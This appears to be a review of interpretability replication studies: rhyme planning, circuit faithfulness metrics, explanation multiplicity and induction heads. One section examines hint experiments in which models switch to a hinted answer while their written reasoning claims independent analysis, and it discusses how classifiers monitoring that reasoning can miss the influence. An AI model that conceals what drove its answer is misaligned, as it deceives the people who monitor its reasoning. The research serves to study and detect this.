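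To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering. They then had the model finish both lines while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often with both lines, so the steered wording hadn't made the rhyme easier to reach. They concluded that Qwen3 does little backward planning in couplets. Ameisen also co-wrote the original study of Claude, so bias against that study's claim is unlikely to explain their conclusion.

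Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and reported backward planning in all of them. Their results may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the two tests are not equally sensitive. To use invented numbers, suppose the right wording raises the chance of a rhyme from 4% to 10% when nothing else suggests it. Regeneration compares those two numbers because it removes the first line and the steering. In Hanna and Ameisen's test the steering is still on, so the new rhyme might appear 40% of the time after one wording and 43% after the other, a difference that is easy to miss. Both findings could be right if the wording of Qwen3's lines makes their rhymes only slightly more likely.

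The lean might also appear only in the last few words. In some couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that entries for a specific word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote "in the night". A model that prepares a three-word phrase could pass the regeneration test without having planned the line. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the test.

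### Three models with rhyme information at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues had also claimed that the plan is located at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this in 14 models from three families, and defined information that can be read from a model separately from information that the model uses. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if inserting activations there from a run with another rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme.

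The largest models in the three families were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B. In all three, a probe at the line break predicted the model's upcoming rhyme more accurately than a probe at the first token of the second line. This advantage tended to grow with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the high scores on couplets are not typical of text in general. All three models therefore satisfy the weaker definition.

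For the stricter definition, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in "a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and "a sudden sense of fear" in the other. They patched the activations at the line break from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt. They counted the rhyme as redirected if the second line then ended in "appear" instead of "night". They took 20 samples for each pair.

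In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the line break redirected up to 63% of rhymes, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate stayed near zero at every layer. When Ma and Rui patched all layers at once, they got these rates:

| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
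| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B scores highly at both positions because the line break gets its information from the last word, so a change to the word reaches the line break too. Patching one layer at a time shows when this transfer happens. In the early layers, changing the last word redirects the rhyme and changing the line break does little. Around layer 30 the pattern reverses. Five attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another, carry out most of the transfer. Patching only the route through these five redirected 57% of rhymes.

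Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B take the rhyme from the last word. Their line breaks may contain rhyme information only because tokens attend to earlier words. Ma and Rui raise this possibility when they discuss the limits of probing.

Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, but Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they steered with averages from 1,000 prompts. Maar and colleagues had already found, using their own prompts, that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. This is the closest agreement between any two of the six studies, and both groups ran the test in nearly the same way.

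Maar and colleagues also prevented Gemma-3-27B from attending to the line break while it wrote the second line. The model still rhymed well, and did badly only when they also blocked the last word of the first line. A change at the line break can redirect the rhyme, but the model can rhyme without attending to the line break. A definition that required a planning site to be necessary would exclude the only model that Ma and Rui accept.

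Ma and Rui's definition also doesn't cover the middle of the line. Their prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and only the line's ending counted. Their "causally active planning site" is therefore close to Hanna and Ameisen's "forward planning", with the place specified.

### How an apparent replication became a partial one

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported an independent replication of the Claude result on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose last line, "And found a hidden passage", was missing its final word. Jacopin suppressed entries for words that rhyme with "about" and added an entry for "around", at one token at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when this change was made at the last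 token of the prompt, and stayed at about 0.00000005 when it was made at any other token. The graph for Claude also had a single spike.

But Claude's spike was at the line break, several words before the rhyme, while the small models' spike was immediately before the rhyming word. An intervention there can change the rhyme even if the model is improvising it. The first version of the paper called the token before the rhyming word "the planning site", the name Lindsey and colleagues had used for the line break, which made the results look more alike than they were.

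The paper's comparison of "steering success" has a similar problem. It gives 70% for Claude, 52.2% for Gemma and 77.7% for Llama. The Claude figure is the share of 25 poems that ended in the added word, but the other two are the probabilities the models assigned to a single word in favourable cases.

In July, Jacopin corrected the claim, renamed the token "the commitment site" and reported that the line break itself had no effect in these models. In September, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, then divided the original claim into three parts that an experiment can test separately:

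- Single position: the intervention works at only one token.
- Line break: that token is the line break before the line, and not the token just before the rhyme.
- Planned word: entries that represent the rhyming word are active at that token before the model writes the line.

A model that improvises could satisfy the first part without the other two. The April result had supported only that part.

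Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In all seven, the intervention worked at a single token at or next to the end of the prompt, but the added word reached a probability of at least 0.1 in only two. Random entries also tended to have their largest effect at the last token, though that effect was much smaller. The concentration at one token therefore partly reflects where any intervention has the most effect, so this result, the part of the claim that replicated, provides the least evidence about planning.

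The April prompts were missing only one word, so the models had almost nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore had them write the whole last line and intervened at the line break before it. In one version of the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, "around" was the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", so the intervention controlled the next word but did not change the rhyme.

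The result of this experiment also depends on which lines are counted. Jacopin had planned to count lines whose last word rhymed with "around", the word added by steering, and their number rose with steering from 21 to 38 of 720. But this count includes lines that begin with "around" and repeat it at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines in which "around" appeared before the last word, the number instead fell with steering from 20 to 4. Jacopin chose this second rule after seeing the data, but it is a better test of planning, because a line that opens with "around" shows only that steering added the word, not that the model planned to rhyme with it.

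For the planned word, Jacopin examined every active entry and found that entries for the coming rhyme were no more common at line breaks than in the middle of lines. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search may have missed the relevant entries. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from a finished rhyme. Jacopin had no tool for doing that with the open transcoders, so looked for entries that point directly at rhyming words. These entries tend to act just before the model outputs a word.

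Jacopin then tested Gemma-2-2B, the only model that rhymed reliably enough, with a method that needs no transcoder. The test used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Patching the line-break activations from one poem into the other at every layer produced the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The line-break activations differed between the two poems, so they held some information about the preceding word, but as in Qwen3-32B, this information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

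Jacopin describes the second and third parts as "not recovered" rather than "refuted". The results may differ from those for Claude because the models are much smaller, because the tools missed the plan, or because the small models improvise. The patching result makes it less likely that the tools missed a plan in Gemma-2-2B.

### Disagreements about words and about models

| Study | What counts as planning | Models | Test | Verdict |
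|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Candidate rhyming words are active before the line and shape it | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress and add entries for words | Plans, at least in some poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | An entry points to a future word, and suppressing it changes the path and removes the word | Gemma-2-2B | Apply both criteria to one couplet | Improvises |
| Maar and colleagues | An early representation brings about the rhyme, and the words in between make it more likely | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steer at one token and regenerate the last word | All plan |
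| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a later word or concept and a context that suits it | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Swap entries for rhyme sounds and compare contexts | Larger models plan forward, with little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Changing the activations at a position redirects the rhyme | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Patch the last word and the line break | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |
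| Jacopin | One position matters, it is the line break, and it holds the planned word | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Steer, count active entries and patch | Only the first part recovered |

The widest disagreement in the table, between "all plan" and "only Gemma-3-27B", is mostly about the definition of a plan. Maar et al. and Ma and Rui could both redirect rhymes from the last word of the first line in most models, and from the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They differ over whether control from the last word counts as a plan, but they would probably predict the same result for another patching experiment on Llama-3.1-70B.

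The conclusion that Gemma-2-2B improvises also depends partly on defining planning as choosing a particular word in advance. But Jacopin's patching test would have detected a plan for a sound if the model had one at the line break, and it found none. Loosening the definition to include sounds therefore wouldn't be enough to make this model a planner in the way that Claude is.

Size explains some of the remaining differences. Larger Qwen3 models were easier to steer towards a new rhyme, and in the Gemma-3 family the line break affected the rhyme only in the largest model. But size can't explain all the differences, because Gemma-2-9B responds to steering at the line break and Llama-3.1-70B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, doesn't. Something else about the models' design or training must matter, but none of the six studies identifies it.

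The choice of tools can change the result even when the model stays the same. In one of Jacopin's combinations, replacing the added entry with another raised the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the word's starting probability. Even then, the word's probability was only 0.009, so a researcher could call the intervention a great success based on the ratio but see no difference in the generated text.

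The prompts matter because researchers can test whether a model plans its rhymes only if it rhymes. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had no training to follow instructions, never rhymed when Jacopin gave it a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time after an introductory couplet. Jacopin left out Llama-3.2-1B because it rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the prompts for the patching test.

One disagreement may still be factual. In April, Jacopin tried steering Gemma-2-2B with average differences, and the target's probability stayed below 0.5% for all 20 rhyme groups. Maar and colleagues redirected rhymes with average differences in every model they tested. The two studies used different prompts, and Jacopin examined the next word, while Maar and colleagues examined complete lines. Running both protocols on the same model and poems would settle whether the results conflict.

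### What the six studies jointly establish

The studies use different definitions, but we can still combine them if we keep the parts of the claim separate. The table covers four of the models.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change at the previous line's last word redirects the rhyme | Not when the change was to word entries | Yes | Yes | Not when the change was to word entries |
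| A change at the line break redirects the rhyme | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence of the coming rhyme at the line break | Entries for words, in about half of poems | Readable by a probe | Readable by a probe | No entries found |
| The words before the rhyme prepare for it | Yes, in the published examples | More than chance | More than chance | No, in one couplet |

The second row has the best support. Three groups using different tools found models in which a change at the line break alters the rhyme the model later writes, so the result for Claude is unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder. The same experiments show that other models, including much larger ones, rhyme without using the line break in this way. Whether a language model plans its rhymes at the line break therefore depends on the model.

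The evidence about the words before the rhyme is weaker. For Claude, it is mainly selected examples. For the open models, it is regeneration rates that subject matter or short phrases might partly explain. But this row comes closest to the ordinary meaning of planning, which involves preparing for a goal as well as having one.

None of the six studies reproduces the full original result in an open model. Gemma-3-27B is the best candidate, since its line break affects the rhyme and its second lines are biased towards that rhyme. A full replication would also need to find entries for particular words, such as "rabbit", at the line break and show that suppressing them changes both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it. If the entries represented only sounds, Gemma-3-27B would still plan under Maar and colleagues' definition, but the claim about planned words would remain specific to Claude.

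## Re-analyses of the same data with different measures

The rhyme studies differed in much more than their definitions. Other researchers have isolated the effect of the measure by applying different measures to the same model and data.

### Whether written reasoning admits the influence of a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People who monitor this text for signs of trouble need to know whether it mentions what affected the answer. Researchers call the reasoning "faithful" if it does.

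One way to test this is with misleading hints. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, but answers B when the prompt adds that a professor favours B. The hint probably changed the answer, so the researcher checks whether the reasoning admits it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, then took 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, and applied three classifiers to the same text:

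- The first searches for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested".
- The second runs the same search and sends the cases it misses to three language models, which decide by majority vote.
- The third is a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The first classifier found an admission in 74.4% of cases, the second in 82.6% and the third in 69.7%. The gap between the second and third varied greatly with the type of hint:

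| Hint | Search and panel | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Information about the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

According to the second classifier, models acknowledge the influence of hints that give someone's opinion more often than that of any other type. According to Sonnet, they acknowledge it less often than that of any other type except hints that give a supposed earlier answer. *Lie to Me* uses Sonnet's figures in its abstract and names these two types as the ones models acknowledge least. The second classifier's figures for the same data would not have supported including opinion hints in that pair.

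Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that the audits of published papers also used, depends on how the verdicts overlap. For the 2,034 sycophancy cases, the counts were:

| | Sonnet: admits | Sonnet: doesn't admit |
|---|---|---|
| Search and panel: admits | 1,095 | 883 |
| Search and panel: doesn't admit | 2 | 54 |

The classifiers agreed in 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 cases, so the observed agreement is 1,149/2,034 = 0.565. The second classifier found an admission in 97.2% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say "admits" in 0.972 × 0.539 of cases and both say "doesn't admit" in 0.028 × 0.461, for an expected agreement of 0.537. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

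κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Despite the low kappa, Sonnet rejected 54 of the 56 cases that the second classifier rejected. The second classifier labeled so many more cases "admits" than Sonnet did that kappa could not have exceeded 0.064, however closely their verdicts matched. On these hints, the classifiers' disagreement is almost entirely about how much a model has to admit to get that label.

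In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then says its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The word search counts this as an admission because it checks whether the text mentions the hint. Sonnet checks whether the text says the answer relied on the hint, so it doesn't count this as an admission, since the model presents its own analysis as the reason for the answer.

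Young considers both readings defensible, and the better choice depends on the purpose. In all these cases the model had switched to the hinted answer, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Sonnet's standard is therefore better for studying whether models explain themselves honestly. If the explanation only needs to serve as a warning, a mention of the professor's suggestion may be enough, since a reader who sees it can investigate further.

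Sonnet is sometimes the more lenient judge. It found more admissions for metadata hints, partly because it counted indirect references. For example, when a model chose D because it seemed to fit the "expected format", Sonnet counted this as a reference to the metadata, but no search pattern matched.

The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the second classifier (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90.

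The study has no human labels. Such labels would show how accurately each classifier applies its own standard, but the labellers would first have to be told which standard to use. Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. Two separately named rates would be clearer, because a range suggests a single quantity that nobody has yet measured precisely.

### How a circuit's score depends on the test

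Researchers also call circuits "faithful", but they mean that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The most studied example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should write "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for it and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They disabled everything outside the circuit and calculated

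score = 100 × (circuit's average preference) / (full model's average preference)

where "preference" is the log odds of the right name over the wrong one.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define a test of circuit faithfulness, and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made the same set of choices. For example, a researcher can disable whole components or only the connections between them, at every position in the text or only at some. The researcher must also choose what replaces the original activations. Replacing them with zeros removes all the information they carry, while using an average over similar prompts, or the activations from one prompt with different names, removes only what varies between prompts.

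Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by disabling components. In the LessWrong post *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues report that disabling connections instead raised the faithfulness score to nearly 150%. The isolated circuit then preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the circuit Wang and colleagues described was less faithful than the one they tested.

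The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. For the real circuit, Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores by averaging last, and scores for some individual prompts exceeded 10,000%.

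A low score doesn't always refute the original claim. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Its score fell to zero when Miller and colleagues used activations from another prompt as replacement values instead of averages. Those activations push the model towards a particular wrong sport. But the researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and disabling the circuit itself destroyed performance with either type of replacement.

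Even in a model built from a known program, which connections belong to the circuit can depend on the test. Miller and colleagues tried to identify the right test by checking which one recovers the known circuit in tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from simple programs. One program reports what share of the characters so far are x's. It uses a connection that carries only information about position, which doesn't vary from prompt to prompt. The connection belongs to the circuit if the test replaces its activations with zeros, which destroys that information, but not if the test replaces them with activations from another prompt, which preserves it.

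Three search methods seemed to perform poorly in an earlier study because it defined the true circuits using zeros but searched for them using activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used activations from other prompts for both the definition and the search, and made all three methods search for connections, every method recovered the true circuits perfectly.

A reader of the LessWrong post argued that there is a correct replacement for the activations once the question is clear, and the person who replied agreed. The test should use zeros if the question is what makes GPT-2 write a name at all, and averages over similar prompts if the question is what makes it write one name rather than another, because those averages preserve the information that a name comes next. But Miller and colleagues see no clear reason to prefer averages to another prompt's activations in general,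 although the results can differ dramatically.

### Thousands of ways to analyse one task

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied several settings at once for the same task in GPT-2 small. They got many different circuits, and no method consistently produced more stable circuits than the others. But different circuits might still lead a researcher to the same conclusion about the model.

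In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) wanted to know whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model, and registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The plan combined seven kinds of choice, including the search method, the replacement activations and the metric, with every option taken from a published implementation. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 7,561 of these, a circuit passed the chosen threshold. A fixed program then wrote a short statement of whether each circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

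If pᵢ is the share of combinations that produce statement i, the chance that two of them disagree is approximately

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₉²)

The most common of the nine statements, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, and "late layers, sparse" had 28.5%. Overall, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. Holding one choice fixed helped only a little:

| Held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
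| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Replacement activations | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, which is also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Circuit size matters so much because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and 60% had either 10 or 10,000. The two most common statements could both be true, although Mahale says they contradict each other. A model's ten most important connections could be in late layers even if most of the 10,000 that contribute something are in early ones.

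Differences in size also account for much of the low overlap between circuits. Mahale measures overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either, and the median was 4%. But if a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, this measure gives only 0.1%. The published sizes imply that in 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. The overlap in those pairs couldn't have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

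The last row of the table is therefore the best evidence of real disagreement. Even among circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about which layers matter most, above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the search methods do find something. Disagreement also varied greatly with size. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, because circuits that large touch every component of the model. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed when the statement still included size.

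These results come from one model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits can share few connections and still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence. After seeing "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, a model should write "D". They kept the task and search method the same but varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixture, with three samples of each, and found 75 circuits in all.

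In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three samples from the same band. But when the researchers tested a circuit from one sample on another sample from the same band, average accuracy in each model was between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original.

They also tested whether connections that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency band were specialised for that band. They added these connections to a core that all the circuits shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band where they had found the connections and by 73.3 points on the others. Specialised connections should have helped much less on the other bands.

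This test can detect specialisation when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed that, in six of them, different components carried out each rule. They then found this difference using the same methods. They also showed how a looser test can hide an incomplete circuit. Accuracy rose by as much as 85 points when they kept every outgoing connection from the components in the shared core, instead of only the selected connections.

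Mahale considers this study the strongest objection to the 2026 results on GPT-2 and responds to it using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Pairs of circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The two studies found similar rates of agreement between circuits but drew opposite conclusions, because only one corrected for chance. In all but the smallest Pythia model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But two circuits that are each right 92% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will still agree on 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of examples, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same examples. Mahale's most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, agreed on 92% of prompts, but Mahale treats them as unrelated because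 kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero.

When two circuits almost always succeed, a low kappa mainly shows that their rare mistakes fall on different examples, not that they succeed in different ways. The experiment that added connections to a shared core is better evidence about how the circuits work, and Mahale's study has no equivalent experiment.

The studies also use different criteria for what counts as a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and each of their circuits in the four larger models recovered at least 80%. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time. More than half of Mahale's circuits passed according to a metric called comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much performance drops when a researcher removes the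 circuit. A circuit of ten connections can be necessary for a task without being able to perform it alone. Repeating Mahale's comparison using only circuits that recover at least 80% of the model's performance would show how much disagreement remains.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested only copying and, in less detail, subject–verb agreement. They didn't check whether circuits specialise at particular positions in the text or through features inside a component.

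### Several circuits that satisfy one definition

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The team could check every possible circuit in these networks, whereas in larger models researchers can examine only a few. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and each circuit had several possible interpretations. When the team started from candidate algorithms instead, several different ones matched the same network's internal workings. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

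*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same group, gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Suppose a circuit counts as an explanation of the network if setting everything outside the circuit to 0 leaves the output unchanged for both inputs.

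| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The definition is explicit, but the first two columns of results show that three circuits satisfy it. Requiring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Since swapping them leaves the network unchanged, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. The tie matters in practice because a researcher who mistook A for the whole mechanism and disabled it would find that the network still worked.

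The last two columns add interventions, and now only the circuit with both components matches the full network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states the general condition by giving each explanation e an average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures the difference between the two answers. The questions, the permitted explanations and D together define the task, which is "identifiable" if only one explanation has the lowest error. Adding questions can eliminate explanations that had matched perfectly, but it can't make an imperfect one perfect. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the remaining explanations.

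A researcher may not need a unique explanation to predict or control the network, but should still report every explanation that fits, as with dictionaries that change between training runs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that mechanistic interpretability has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and propose studying when two models share an interpretation.

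### Explanations that also fit untrained networks

The "dead salmon" in the title comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotional content, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for the increased chance of a false match.

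*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the name to analyses that find an explanation in a network known to lack the relevant mechanism. It cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. To guard against this, it recommends running the same analysis on several randomised networks. If B is the number of randomised networks, and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

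p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers compared probes on BERT, a language model from Google, with probes on networks with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones at any layer. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" usually appears in negative reviews. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained network than on the randomised ones only in the middle layers.

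BERT may still have learned something about sentiment from its training. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, and a test on more than the 1,000 sentences used here might have detected that advantage. But "a probe beats guessing" is a poor definition of having learned sentiment if untrained networks also meet it.

Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. In a third experiment, the researchers tested whether probes could read the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. Probes on the word vectors reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better. This comparison tests whether the later layers add anything. Randomising the word vectors too would have tested whether training matters at all,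 which is further from the "learned" condition in the formal definition of a world model.

An untrained control can't distinguish between explanations that perform equally well. In the two-component example, A alone and B alone reproduce the network equally well, so each would outperform a set of randomised networks by the same margin.

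## Definitions that several studies have shared

Researchers sometimes test an earlier claim using its original definition instead of writing their own. They have done this longest with induction heads, components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Researchers who study introspection in language models started with competing definitions, but one group has recently reused another's.

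### How to identify an induction head

At each position in a text, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the tokens before it, and copies more information from the tokens with larger weights. In "The ferry to Oban was late, so the ferry to", an induction head at the second "to" gives most of its weight to "Oban" and makes "Oban" more likely as the next word.

Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in 2021 but, as they later acknowledged, left the definition vague. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made it precise. They give the model a sequence of random tokens that repeats, so that a head can't rely on pairs of words that are common in ordinary text. An induction head has two properties on such a sequence:

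- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: it raises the model's score for the token it attends to.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the first property. If a sequence of N tokens appears twice, and a(i, j) is the weight that the head at position i gives to position j, the induction score is

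I = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N − 1)

Take the sequence "lamp seven green boat lamp seven green boat", with N = 4 and invented weights:

| Current token | Token an induction head should attend to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Second "lamp" (position 5) | First "seven" (position 2) | 0.9 |
| Second "seven" (position 6) | First "green" (position 3) | 0.8 |
| Second "green" (position 7) | First "boat" (position 4) | 0.7 |

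The score is the average, 0.8. A head that spread its weight evenly would score (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7)/3, or about 0.17. The difference between the two scores is clearer with longer sequences. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best heads in eight small models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, and a random head would score about 0.011.

Olsson and colleagues measure copying by calculating how much the head raises the score of each token in the sample, ignoring any decreases, and finding the share of the total increase that goes to the attended token. Many later studies use only the attention half of the definition and don't measure copying. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high attention scores usually copy too, but *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that an attention-only score was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction than a score that includes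 copying.

The formula has also been more reliable than the verbal description. In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues introduced an error when they corrected their description of prefix matching. It now says that the head attends to tokens that "were followed by" the current one. In the example, the head at the second "seven" would attend to "lamp" instead of "green". Their next sentence and their examples still identify the right token, and later researchers' formulas use that token.

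Outside researchers could apply the definition almost at once, and Olsson and colleagues published two outside replications with their own results. Redwood Research found induction heads in small two-layer models and replaced one head's attention with a simple rule based on exact matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the head's contribution to the model's predictions, and extending it to match the last two tokens as well recovered another 10%. Tom Lieberum, a master's student, used the published criterion to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organisations had trained.

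### Whether induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

They noted that researchers measured in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy: the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model must solve a new one. The other is how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. They chose the second because it doesn't depend on a selection of tasks, and assumed that on average it goes along with the first. If L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token,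 the measure is

L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

(Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the other order, but later studies mostly use this one.)

Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means the model gave the correct late token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct early one. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never improved much, and they can't form ordinary induction heads, which need a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each token. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form induction heads, one-layer models improved too. Removing induction heads from small models reduced the difference. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, and they described their case as circumstantial.

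Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They still identified induction heads by attention score, and compared them with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer.

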